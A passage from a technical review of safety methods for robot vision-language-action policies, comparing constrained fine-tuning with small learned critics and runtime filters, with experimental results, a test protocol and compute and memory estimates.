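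Further training can eliminate an ability completely. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a two-armed robot policy's success at placing things fell to 0% after further training on demonstrations of picking things up. Further training can also weaken a policy's ability to handle other objects and goals. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports that supervised training on LIBERO-Spatial caused a rapid drop in performance on tasks from two other LIBERO groups, such as picking up ketchup.

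A pretrained policy may have lost some abilities before a safety team receives it. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, only on robot data. The model's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the figure may overstate how much visual understanding it lost. Mixing robot data and picture questions in equal parts did not prevent the drop.

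All these results come from supervised training. SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo use reinforcement learning, for which the evidence is more encouraging. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO tasks one after another, with a reward for success and no access to earlier tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. They then removed one part of this method at a time. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in success rate on a task, in percentage points, after the policy has trained on later tasks.

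| Training on LIBERO-Spatial | Success on trained tasks at the end | Forgetting | Change in success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Supervised training instead | 29.9% | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| Much smaller network (12 million parameters) | 13.1% | 11.4 | −56.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | −51.5 |

With all three ingredients, the policy kept its earlier skills and improved on tasks it had not practised. Without any one of them, its success on held-out tasks fell to about 1% or less. The small network's forgetting score was mild, probably because it had learned little to forget. These results are relevant to SafeVLA because the trainable part of its SPOC policy has roughly 19 million parameters, much closer in size to the small network than to OpenVLA-OFT. However, SPOC also practised differently, in many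 houses instead of on one task after another.

Held-out success also rose by 2.7 points for π0 on kitchen tasks and by 11.0 points for OpenVLA in another simulator. But reinforcement learning alone does not prevent forgetting. In the LIBERO-Spatial experiments, PPO without its usual limit on update size erased other skills, as supervised training did, and the limit only delayed the loss. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports forgetting under reinforcement learning, but in vision-language models that answer questions rather than control robots.

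These measurements cover only the robot used in fine-tuning. If the original policy could also control other robots, the measurements would not show a loss of that ability.

### What limits the loss

LoRA writes each adapted weight matrix as

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen original and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. In the tests by Hu, Shim and colleagues, the correction had about 100 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the policy. Its small size does not fully explain the protection. When they widened $B$ and $A$ sixteenfold, forgetting rose only to 0.6 points, although the average complexity of the change per layer was then close to that of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning spread its changes very unevenly, and they suspect that drastic changes to a few layers overwrite old knowledge. They also found that policies with a continuous action generator, as in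 π0, often need a tighter limit.

LoRA can also help earlier, when developers first turn a vision-language model into a robot policy. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (*Actions as Language*, 2025) express robot actions as ordinary language, which is close enough to the model's original training data that the model can learn them with LoRA alone. They report that this prevents catastrophic forgetting.

Reinforcement learning also limits drift, because it only raises or lowers the probability of actions the policy already tries. Supervised training can push the policy towards movements it would almost never have made. However, relying on actions the policy already tries also limits what safety training can teach. If π0.5 almost never reaches for the mug from the right, training it with a penalty on hitting the glass will produce few examples of the safe reach to reinforce.

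Developers can also freeze the parts of the network that process images and language. *π_RL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that trains only π0.5's action expert. With one of the two methods tested, success on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark rose from 40.1% to 90.9% in familiar settings, from 26.4% to 49.3% in unfamiliar ones, and from 16.6% to 34.5% in settings with distracting objects and containers. These tests all involve picking and placing, so they give little evidence about other skills. A less restrictive option is to penalise changes to the visual encoder, as a method called DeLock does according to *RAFT* (2026).

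A penalty can also discourage the policy's behaviour from drifting. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, add such a term to the PPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the current policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Mixing demonstrations into training was also tried as an alternative to the penalty. OpenVLA was tested in its training environment and in 15 altered versions with changed images, instructions or movements.

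| Training | Environment steps | Success in training environment | Success in altered environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO with drift penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO with demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| PPO alone | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

The drift penalty halved the practice needed to reach a given level but did not raise the final level. The altered environments also test how robust the trained skill is, not whether the policy kept skills that the training left out.

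In safety training, the penalty has a drawback that doesn't arise when the only goal is task success, because the reference policy itself behaves harmfully. Suppose the reference policy knocks over a glass when it reaches from the left, which it does 60% of the time, and reaches from the right the other 40%. If training cuts the reaches from the left to 30%, the KL divergence is 0.19. If it cuts them to 1%, the divergence is 2.09, about eleven times as much. The penalty is therefore strongest when the policy has almost stopped making the harmful movement. Poyarkov and colleagues phase their penalty out by step 300,000, which would allow the rest of training to remove the movement. A team could also switch the penalty off in states that a critic flags as dangerous, though it would have to test whether that works.

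Mixed-in demonstrations raise the same concern if they contain careless movements. The demonstrations can come from the policy itself. In the experiment where a policy forgot how to place things, the researchers also recorded the original policy on a wider range of pick-and-place tasks, then trained on its predicted actions together with a few expert examples. The resulting policy succeeded at picking up cubes 90% of the time, compared with 65% after training on expert examples alone. A safety team would have to remove any recordings that contain violations before training on them.

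Strong protection against drift can slow learning. Hu, Shim and colleagues tested one method that merges old and new weights and another that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Success on the trained tasks of LIBERO-Spatial rose by about 9 points with each, compared with 24 points for LoRA alone. Held-out success also rose less. A policy trained with constrained fine-tuning might likewise learn less about avoiding the glass.

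Freezing a policy does not necessarily give it the best abilities on new tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised training on successful episodes with two methods that use a learned critic of task success. One method leaves the policy frozen and executes the highest-scoring of several sampled action chunks. The other updates the policy towards chunks that the critic scores highly. As the variety of training tasks grew, both critic methods improved more on unseen tasks than supervised training did, and updating the policy worked better than keeping it frozen. The critic scored progress, not risk, so the result may not hold once training includes a safety cost.

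### What the safety studies tested

Neither SafeVLA nor ShieldVLA has been tested on achievable tasks outside the families used in training, so it is unknown whether constrained fine-tuning preserves a policy's other skills. Tayal and Nambi changed only colours and lighting, and neither method's success rate fell by more than 5 points. Zhang and colleagues also changed materials, and their test with unreachable goals measures how safely the robot fails, not whether it keeps its earlier skills.

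Tayal and Nambi's main results also include VisionCBF, a method that combines control barrier functions with camera images. Success again excludes episodes with a violation, although their appendix defines success for the car as reaching the goal.

| Environment | Unconstrained: success / cost | VisionCBF: success / cost | SafeVLA: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles | 8% / 45.7 | 18% / 1.31 | 22% / 2.66 |
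| Wheeled robot | 30% / 22.2 | 38% / 12.1 | 34% / 14.6 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 45% / 13.2 | 24% / 1.22 | 59% / 1.82 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 15% / 14.1 | 18% / 6.34 | 34% / 8.98 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10% / 45.0 | 29% / 6.8 | 34% / 13.4 |

VisionCBF has a lower safety cost than SafeVLA in all five environments and a lower success rate in four. With 200 episodes per method, only the success-rate gaps on the two Safety-CHORES tasks, 35 and 16 points, are clearly larger than chance would explain. The other three gaps are 4 or 5 points, about one standard error.

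Tayal and Nambi do not establish that this is a direct comparison of an external filter with constrained fine-tuning. Their appendix does not explain how they ran VisionCBF or which policy it used, and they list only the unconstrained policy and SafeVLA in their description of the baselines. In their review of earlier work, they describe VisionCBF as a runtime filter on a fixed policy, but the 2025 paper they cite for it is called *Semi-supervised Safe Visuomotor Policy Synthesis using Barrier Certificates*, which suggests a method for training a policy.

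If VisionCBF did filter the unconstrained policy, the navigation result is a good example of a policy losing ability while its weights stay the same. Violation-free success fell from 45% to 24%, while the safety cost fell by 91%. The results do not include plain task completion, so we can't tell whether the robot froze, ran out of time or finished with a small violation.

### A test protocol

A fair test starts every design from the same policy checkpoint and compares five versions:

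| Version | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Original policy | The abilities to preserve |
| Original policy with filter | The effect of vetoes and recoveries |
| Policy fine-tuned on reward alone | Gains and losses from further training as such |
| Policy fine-tuned with safety costs | The added effect of the costs |
| Policy fine-tuned with safety costs, with filter | The combination |

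A team needs a version of the policy fine-tuned on reward alone to tell whether the policy lost a skill because of the safety costs or would have lost it in any further training.

The test tasks should fall into three groups. The first contains tasks from the safety training, in new scenes. The second contains tasks that the original policy could do and that were not used to train the critic or fine-tune the policy, including some with new objects and some with differently worded instructions. The third contains tasks with nothing breakable nearby, where almost every veto is unnecessary and any loss of speed or success shows excess caution. If the policy is meant to control several robots, each needs its own tests. The team should set thresholds and cost budgets on separate tasks, because tuning them on the test tasks would inflate the results of whichever design has more settings to adjust.

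For each version and task group, the team should report the success rate, the safety rate and the share of episodes that are both successful and safe. The team should measure this joint rate directly, because if success and safety are both 80%, it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. For π0.5 on LIBERO, 96.6% of episodes succeeded and Fan and colleagues counted 21.4% as unsafe successes, so 75.2% were both successful and safe. The team should also count timeouts separately from other failures and record how often the filter intervened.

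Fan and colleagues attach 95% Wilson intervals to such shares. For a share $\hat p$ measured over $n$ episodes, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a policy succeeds in 170 of 200 episodes, its measured success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79.4% to 89.3%. A filter could easily lower the success rate by several points without the difference showing up reliably in a test of that size.

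Giving every version the same starting positions makes the test more sensitive, because the team can compare matched episodes. Suppose the original policy succeeds in 176 of 200 episodes and the filtered one in 166. If the team treats these as separate samples, the 5-point difference is compatible with chance. But if the filter turned 14 successes into failures and only 4 failures into successes, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

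A statistically insignificant difference does not prove that the policy kept its abilities. The team should decide before testing how large a loss it would accept. If the true success rates are equal and near 85%, and the episodes are not matched, the team needs about 800 episodes per version for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss of more than 5 percentage points. Each task group needs that many episodes per version, since a policy can lose one skill entirely while its average across all tasks stays the same.

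## Whether a smaller critic understands the scene well enough

Critics usually have far fewer trainable parameters than the policies they check. The critic that Tayal and Nambi used to train their wheeled robot has about 0.9 million on top of a frozen image encoder, while π0.5 has about 3.3 billion parameters in total. SafeLoop also trains only a small network, but places it on a frozen vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. A "small critic" can therefore mean a small model or a small trainable part on a large frozen one, and only the large frozen model brings general knowledge from web images and text.

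### The argument for a small critic

The argument has three premises:

1. Judging whether a movement is dangerous is a narrower task than producing the movement.
2. A narrower task takes less knowledge.
3. A model that needs less knowledge can be smaller.

The critic outputs one number, while π0.5 on two-armed robots outputs 50 actions of at least 18 numbers each, or at least 900 numbers per chunk. The critic also doesn't need to work out how to grasp a mug by its handle. But its input is larger than the policy's, because it receives those numbers as well as the images. Danger also involves more of the scene than the task does. The policy has to find the mug to pick it up, but to approve the reach, the critic has to account for the glass, the plate behind it and anything else the arm might touch.

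How much a critic needs to know about the scene depends on which harms count. For collisions, position and shape are enough. A control barrier function with no learned parameters keeps the gripper away from a glass if another component measures the distance. Other harms depend on what an object is and what the person asked for.

The last premise leaves out where a critic's knowledge comes from. A small network can learn to flag wine glasses if its training episodes contain enough broken ones, but a large vision-language model may treat a glass decanter as breakable even if no robot episode contained one. If that is right, a small critic should do about as well as a large one in scenes like its training data and worse elsewhere.

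### When danger depends on meaning

Small changes to the table with the mug and the glass show which harms require more than geometry:

| Scene | Dangerous movement | What the critic has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Glass 3 cm to the left of the mug | Reaching from the left | Where the glass is |
| Same scene, but the instruction is "pick up the glass" | Hitting the mug | Which object the words refer to |
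| A sponge in place of the glass | None, if a displaced sponge does no harm | Breakable objects from soft ones |
| The mug holds hot coffee | Lifting the mug fast or at a tilt | A full mug from an empty one |

Some critics fail on the changed instruction whatever their size. The images are the same and the proposed action chunk may be too, but the task is now to close the gripper on the glass. A critic that receives only images and actions gives an identical chunk the same score under both instructions, so one of the scores is wrong. SafeLoop's critic receives the instruction, and AEGIS passes it to a general vision-language model, which identifies the obstacle.

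With some labels, a critic doesn't need to recognise fragile objects. Under the constraints of Fan and colleagues, any object other than the target that moves more than 5 mm counts as a violation. A critic trained on such labels can treat the sponge and the glass alike, so a small model is enough, but it also vetoes harmless nudges of the sponge. A picture may show that the coffee mug is full but rarely shows how hot the coffee is. A larger model can't recover a temperature that the sensors never recorded, although it might guess that a mug beside a coffee machine is hot.

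### Detecting danger and choosing a safe movement

A critic that recognises danger in general may still be unable to choose the safe reach when given two. Bolla measured the two abilities separately in the workshop paper *Detecting Is Not Choosing*.

Both measurements use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half:

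$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{unsafe}} > q_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(q_{\text{unsafe}} = q_{\text{safe}})$$

AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ordering. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so an operator can't use it to choose one.

The meaning of a critic's AUROC depends on which cases go into the comparison. Suppose a critic scores 20 chunks. Ten come from a moment when the gripper is half a metre from the glass, and all are safe. The other ten come from a moment when the gripper is right beside the glass, and eight of them would hit it. The critic gives each of the first ten a risk of 0.1 and each of the others 0.7. Of the 8 × 12 = 96 pairs of an unsafe and a safe chunk, it orders 80 correctly and ties on 16, so its pooled AUROC is (80 + 8)/96 = 0.92. But beside the glass it gives every chunk the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5 and it can't help the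 robot choose a safe one.

Bolla first measured how much a perfect judge could achieve, using the filter that checks up to 16 of the policy's chunks in an exact copy of the simulator. The robot executed five of each chunk's ten actions before the next decision. The filter raised the safety rate in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. For the weaker π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the rate rose from 40.4% to 63.4%. With π0.5, the filter departed from the policy's first proposal at fewer than 5% of decisions. The largest gain, on RoboCasa, came mostly from a single coffee-machine task.

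Next, Bolla trained six critics on simulator labels for all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five received the candidate chunk together with exact object positions, the policy's internal features or camera images. The sixth received only the current state. The test used object layouts that the critics had not trained on. Only "contested" decisions, those with both safe and unsafe candidates, count toward within-state ranking.

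| Model | Detection (pooled AUROC) | Within-state ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic without the action | 0.864 | 0.5 by construction |
| Five critics with the action | 0.778–0.864 | 0.551–0.560 |
| Learned model of object movement | not reported | 0.571 |
| Latent world model on image features | not reported | 0.46 and 0.45 on two task groups |

The critic that was not given the action detected danger as well as the best of the other critics. A high pooled score therefore mostly reflects how dangerous the situation is, such as how close the gripper is to the glass. At 104 contested decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick, but it was still far from matching the exact simulator.

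Larger pretrained models did no better. Cosmos Policy, which builds on a pretrained video generation model, predicted the final position of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm from assuming that nothing moves.

Poor perception can't fully explain the critics' poor ranking, because the critic given exact object positions also ranked near chance. A shortage of useful training examples may explain it. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (about 3.6%) were contested, and all came from one policy. When Bolla later retrained the critics with more contested decisions, within-state ranking improved slightly, but the share of safe picks didn't change detectably. Giving the contested decisions more weight, training on them alone, or using a loss that rewards correct ranking didn't measurably help. More varied contested decisions or data from several policies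 might help.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, propose a training method for this problem, although they apply it to task success. Their verifier scores candidate chunks from the internal features of a frozen policy. It learns from whole episodes labelled as success or failure, with more weight on moments where the policy's proposals differ:

$$u = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[z_j^{(k)}\big], \qquad w = e^{\beta \tilde u}$$

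Here $z_j^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th of $d$ numbers that represent candidate $k$ inside the policy, $\tilde u$ is the spread $u$ relative to the rest of the episode, and $w$ is the weight. With β = 1, a moment whose spread is one standard deviation above the episode's average gets 7.4 times the weight of one whose spread is one standard deviation below it.

DIVER improved task success by up to 13.6% over taking a single sample and beat a verifier built on a vision-language model by 4.6%. This supports the argument that a small critic can judge task progress, where good and bad grasps may look different. Nobody has tested the method on safety labels, and Bolla's failed attempts at reweighting are a reason to doubt that it would work for them.

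### Why millimetres matter

The candidates at one moment often differ very little, and the displacement limit is only 5 mm. To test how exact a model has to be, Bolla gave the simulator slightly wrong object positions. On LIBERO-Spatial, a median error of 2.35 mm barely affected detection, with an AUROC of 0.95. But in contested decisions where the first choice was unsafe, the filter picked a safe candidate only 61% of the time, down from 100%. A random pick would succeed 28% of the time.

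In full episodes, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss comes from how the check works. If the copy has the glass 6 mm from its starting point, the limit already appears broken, so a real collision raises no new alarm. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

A low median error also hides the larger errors that reduce safety. A network that read positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm on objects unrelated to the task, but its error reached 3.4 mm on the worst tenth of readings. On objects the robot was meant to handle, the median was 2.85 mm. The network's safety gain was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of a similar median, and it falsely reported a limit as already broken at a quarter of decisions. FoundationPose, a general method for tracking objects, preserved only 31% of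 the rescues that exact positions made possible on LIBERO-Spatial. It preserved 69% on LIBERO-10, even though it sometimes misplaced an object by almost half a metre.

Some of what the filter needs, such as friction, isn't visible. With all the limits in force on LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction reduced the share of safe picks more than a 9.42 mm error in position did. A larger vision model might guess from a mug's appearance how easily it slides, but measuring friction to within 10% from a picture is harder.

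These results come from simulated tasks with narrow variation, and some rest on few decisions. The 61% figure, for example, comes from 18 decisions. Real cameras and contact would probably make fine distinctions harder, but in a real kitchen it might be acceptable for a glass to move by a centimetre, which would make the distinctions coarser.

### When the policy offers no safe choice

Even a perfect ranking fails if every candidate is dangerous. On LIBERO-Spatial, Bolla found that when π0.5's first choice was unsafe, all 64 candidates were dangerous 43% of the time. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 eliminated only a quarter of the decisions with no safe candidate.

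Holding the arm still or moving it before drawing new samples helped much more. At 106 decisions where all 16 candidates were unsafe, drawing new samples alone produced a safe one in 6% of cases. Holding the arm still first raised this to 66%, and moving the arm first raised it to 76%. A critic that recognises danger and triggers a pause may therefore prevent harm that ranking the candidates could not.

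The exact filter used its two short lifts at fewer than 2% of decisions, but they occurred in 74% of the LIBERO-Spatial episodes that it made safe. Removing the lifts lowered the safety rate by 5.8 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points on LIBERO-10. Lifts alone did nearly as well as the full filter, so the critic may have the easier job of comparing the proposed chunk with only one or two quite different movements. However, this comparison used the exact simulator, and Bolla did not test whether a learned critic could make it.

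The full filter lowered the success rate on LIBERO-10 by 5 points, the largest loss in any of the tests. Other losses were at most 3 points. The share of LIBERO-10 episodes that were both successful and safe still rose from 62.0% to 81.5%, because the filter prevented violations in many episodes that would otherwise have finished with one.

### Small scorers and rare images

A large model can also pass its knowledge to a small critic during training, as ShieldVLA's image scorer does. For the household robot, Tayal and Nambi had the scorer judge, among other things, whether the robot had touched something sharp or hot and whether it had disturbed a fragile or stacked object. The small critic therefore doesn't have to make these judgments from general knowledge.

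Their paper tested only two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is weak support for its conclusion that scorers with fewer than 8 billion parameters fail on rare images. The images came from the wheeled robot at moments close to contact, where an error matters most.

| Scorer | AUROC, original five questions | AUROC, seven questions | Cost, new colours | Cost, new lighting |
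|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.500 | 0.550 | 8.52 | 7.60 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.608 | 7.80 | 5.70 |

The last two columns give the safety cost of the policy after training with each scorer. The smaller scorer often returned the same number for all five questions about an image, so its answers on distance, heading and contact gave no separate information. The larger one avoided this but was hardly better than chance until the questions improved. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the two extra questions after comparing pairs of images that the scorer had ranked in the wrong order.

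These AUROC values come from 160 images, so each has a margin of error of at least about 0.09. They do not establish 8 billion parameters as a minimum size. The policies trained with the larger scorer had lower costs under new colours and lighting. In familiar scenes, the cost was 6.90 against 7.59, and success was about equal (54% and 56%). The 0.69 gap in cost is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.43.

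On household navigation, the larger scorer reached an AUROC of 0.548 and the smaller one 0.539. Those figures understate how well both scorers did, because labeling by episode also marks harmless early images as unsafe. The larger scorer's ratings correlated more strongly with an episode's total safety cost, but the rank correlation was still weak, at 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the smaller scorer.

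### Borrowing the policy's representation

A critic can get knowledge from the policy's internal features instead of from a second large model. SAFE, the failure detector that Lou and colleagues compared with SafeLoop, does this, as does DIVER. For the arm and the household robot, Tayal and Nambi gave the critic a frozen copy of the policy's image encoder.

The policy's features are particularly useful for identifying which object the robot is meant to touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this information in the attention heads of a frozen π0.5. An attention head computes how strongly one part of the input influences another, for example how much each patch of the camera image contributes to the next movement. A few heads concentrate on the object the robot is about to handle, and the paper's filter, KNOWS, uses the one with the clearest signal.

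The method takes four steps:

1. An image segmentation model outlines the movable objects, and the filter fits an ellipsoid around each.
2. The filter adds up the attention on each object over the last few frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that a large plate doesn't win merely because it is large.
3. If one object leads clearly, the filter treats it as the target. All others become obstacles.
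4. As in AEGIS, a control barrier function keeps the gripper's ellipsoid away from the obstacles.

If no object is clearly the most likely target, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, including the mug. The robot may then fail to reach the mug, but an uncertain guess about the target won't make it hit the glass.

Park, Zhang and colleagues chose the attention head from four π0.5 episodes and tested it on SafeLIBERO. They added a third level in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. The comparison filter receives the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The figures below average the four task groups:

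| Obstacle | Filter | Collision rate | Success rate | Successful without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | None | 87.6% | 55.0% | 11.5% |
| Still, near the target | Position fixed at start | 17.8% | 73.0% | 63.1% |
| Still, near the target | KNOWS | 23.6% | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Still, in the path | None | 77.0% | 57.8% | 20.0% |
| Still, in the path | Position fixed at start | 23.9% | 67.8% | 55.6% |
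| Still, in the path | KNOWS | 31.3% | 71.1% | 53.8% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Position fixed at start | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

With still obstacles, KNOWS performed almost as well as a filter that has exact information. With moving obstacles, its collision rate was 44 percentage points lower than that filter's, though much of this advantage comes from tracking the obstacle, which any filter with a fast enough detector could do. KNOWS did worst on the long tasks, where it hit a still obstacle in the path in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the fixed-position filter. It protects only the gripper, and the attention it uses doesn't indicate fragility or heat, so it steers equally far around the glass and the sponge.

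### Shared blind spots

Reusing the policy's encoder also makes the critic less independent of the policy. If the encoder produces nearly the same features for an empty tablecloth and for one with a clear glass on it, a critic that reads only those features gives both scenes nearly the same score. Training the critic more doesn't help, because the difference is missing from its input.

Suppose the policy proposes a harmful action chunk at 5% of decisions, and in testing the critic misses one harmful chunk in ten. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes, harmful chunks get through at 0.5% of decisions. But if half of the harmful proposals come from scenes that the shared encoder misrepresents, and the critic misses all of those, harmful chunks get through at 2.5% + 0.25% = 2.75% of decisions, more than five times as often. The critic would still miss only one in ten in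 a test limited to scenes the encoder handles well.

KNOWS has a more direct version of this problem. If π0.5 mistakes the glass for the mug, it may attend to the glass, and the filter would then stop treating the glass as an obstacle just as the gripper moves toward it. Park, Zhang and colleagues found that the attention signal weakens when the policy is failing. Across 80 long episodes, 44 of them successful, attention on the target early in the episode separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89. They also expect a weaker policy to have more erratic attention, which would make the filter less reliable. However, a system could use the same signal as a warning and hand over to a person when attention on the target is low.

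The policy's own features can sometimes be enough for a critic. π0.5 may represent the glass well enough and hit it anyway, because imitation never penalised the contact. A critic can then learn from the same features that the contact is unsafe. A team can check whether the features encode the glass's position by training a small network to predict it from the frozen features, then testing that network on new scenes with clear, dark and partly hidden glasses. If the network fails, a separate encoder or a depth camera is the better choice. Robot training may also have degraded the features, as the collapse of Qwen3-VL's scores on questions about pictures suggests.

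A critic with a separate encoder shares fewer of the policy's errors but still shares some. Two networks trained on similar web images may both miss clear glass, and both receive the same camera frames. A depth camera or a force sensor fails for different reasons.

### What a larger model buys

For detection, better pretrained features seem to help up to a point. Zhong and colleagues compared several inputs for predicting collisions on LIBERO. The pooled AUROC was 0.71 for a model that used a single image, 0.79 with general image features, 0.83 with features from a video model, and 0.88 for their full system. These models also differ in training and in the number of frames they receive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. SafeLoop performed worse without images or with only one frame, which also suggests that the critic's inputs matter a great deal. Removing the action from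 the full system lowered the AUROC only to 0.84, a second sign that pooled detection depends mostly on the situation.

We lack evidence that larger critics are better at ranking actions within the same state. Bolla's critics differed in their inputs and training losses but not systematically in size, and the larger video model also failed. Zhong and colleagues cut collisions from 18% to 9% of episodes by ranking candidates with a learned model and no other filter. But their system is designed to combine samples from the policy with movements from a planner and a library of fixed skills. These candidates can differ by far more than a few millimetres, so choosing among them is easier than choosing among 16 samples from one policy. They planned a separate test of whether the top-ranked candidate is actually safer than the policy's first choice, but did not run it.

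General knowledge should matter most in unfamiliar scenes, and the 8-billion-parameter scorer's lower safety costs under new colours and lighting are some evidence of this. But new colours are a mild test. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues handled a recoloured bag of sweets but not a stiffer one. A model that recognises more objects would not necessarily predict their movement better.

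A direct test would train critics of, say, 10 million, 300 million and 3 billion parameters on the same labelled chunks, including many contested decisions from several policies. Each size would need one version with its own encoder and one with the policy's. The test would measure how well each critic ranks chunks from the same state, with separate results for familiar objects, new objects of a familiar kind and hazards that depend on meaning, such as a full mug beside an empty one. Until someone runs this test, a team with a small critic can reasonably use it to decide when the arm should stop or retreat, but has little basis for trusting it to choose between two similar reaches past the glass.

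## Compute, delay and data that each design needs

A small critic may also appeal to a team because it usually needs less training than a policy with billions of parameters. Training, unsafe trials and labels are needed only once, but a critic uses memory and power and adds delay for as long as the robot runs. Constrained fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the memory, power or time the robot needs while running.

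### Training time

Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA on eight NVIDIA B200s, which are data-centre GPUs, and list the time for each environment.

| Environment and policy | Simulated steps | Hours on 8 GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles, small custom controller | 2 million | 0.5 | 4 |
| Wheeled robot, OmniVLA | 12 million | 8 | 64 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation, SPOC | 15 million | 50 | 400 |
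| Safety-CHORES fetching, SPOC | 25 million | 85 | 700 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder, OpenVLA-OFT | 15 million | 24 | 192 |

The household navigation run took twice as many GPU-hours as the arm run for the same number of steps, even though its policy, SPOC, has far fewer parameters than the arm's OpenVLA-OFT, which has about 7 billion. The simulator is a likelier cause of the difference than policy size. The household runs render rooms for two cameras at 384 × 224 pixels, while the arm needs one 96 × 96 image. OpenVLA-OFT also plans several actions in each pass through the network. The SafeVLA baseline received the same number of steps, so its runs probably took roughly as long.

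One training run is rarely enough when safety costs are in the objective. A team that tried three cost budgets for the arm, with three random seeds each, would need nine runs, or 1,728 GPU-hours. Changing a critic's veto threshold takes no training, but the team still has to test the new value.

ShieldVLA's image scoring may take more compute than the table suggests. Scoring 25,600 images from the wheeled robot with the 8-billion-parameter model took 26 minutes on eight GPUs. Tayal and Nambi treat scoring as a small computation done before training, but their algorithm calls for scoring every new image during training. At the same speed, scoring 12 million images would take about 200 hours, but the whole reported run took 8 hours. Presumably they reused stored scores or scored only a fraction of the images.

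*SafeDojo* replaces most simulator steps with generated video. For each of SafeLIBERO's four task groups, it fine-tuned the world model for 5,000 optimisation steps, trained the success classifier and contact predictor for 20 passes each through the data, and updated the policy 20 to 100 times. A new task group would need the same kind of training again.

Lou and colleagues give no training time for SafeLoop, so its GPU-hours can't be set beside these.

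### Training memory

Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes 16 bytes per parameter in 32-bit precision. The weight takes 4 bytes, its gradient 4, and two running averages that Adam keeps take 4 each. Frozen parameters need no gradient or averages and can stay in 16-bit precision at 2 bytes each. With $N$ trained and $F$ frozen parameters, the memory in bytes is

$$M = 16N + 2F$$

| What the team trains | Trained parameters | Frozen parameters | Memory |
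|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenVLA | 7 billion | 0 | 112 GB |
| OpenVLA with low-rank adaptation | 100 million | 7 billion | 15.6 GB |
| All of π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 0 | 52.8 GB |
| Only π0.5's action expert | 300 million | 3 billion | 10.8 GB |
| A whole 3-billion-parameter critic | 3 billion | 0 | 48 GB |
| A small head on a frozen 3-billion-parameter model | 1 million | 3 billion | 6 GB |

Full training of OpenVLA would not fit on a 96 GB graphics card, while low-rank adaptation needs about a seventh of the memory. This saving applies to both constrained fine-tuning and critics. For the arm, Tayal and Nambi trained all of the action head and low-rank corrections to the language model's layers.

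The figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. Low-rank adaptation saves much less of this memory, because gradients still pass back through the frozen layers to reach the corrections. Training a head on top of a frozen model avoids this problem because the team can run the large model once per image, store its output and reuse it throughout training. When activations don't fit in memory, a team can split each update into smaller pieces, which takes longer. SafeDojo, for example, splits its policy-update batches of 8,192 into pieces of 32.

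### Memory and power on the robot

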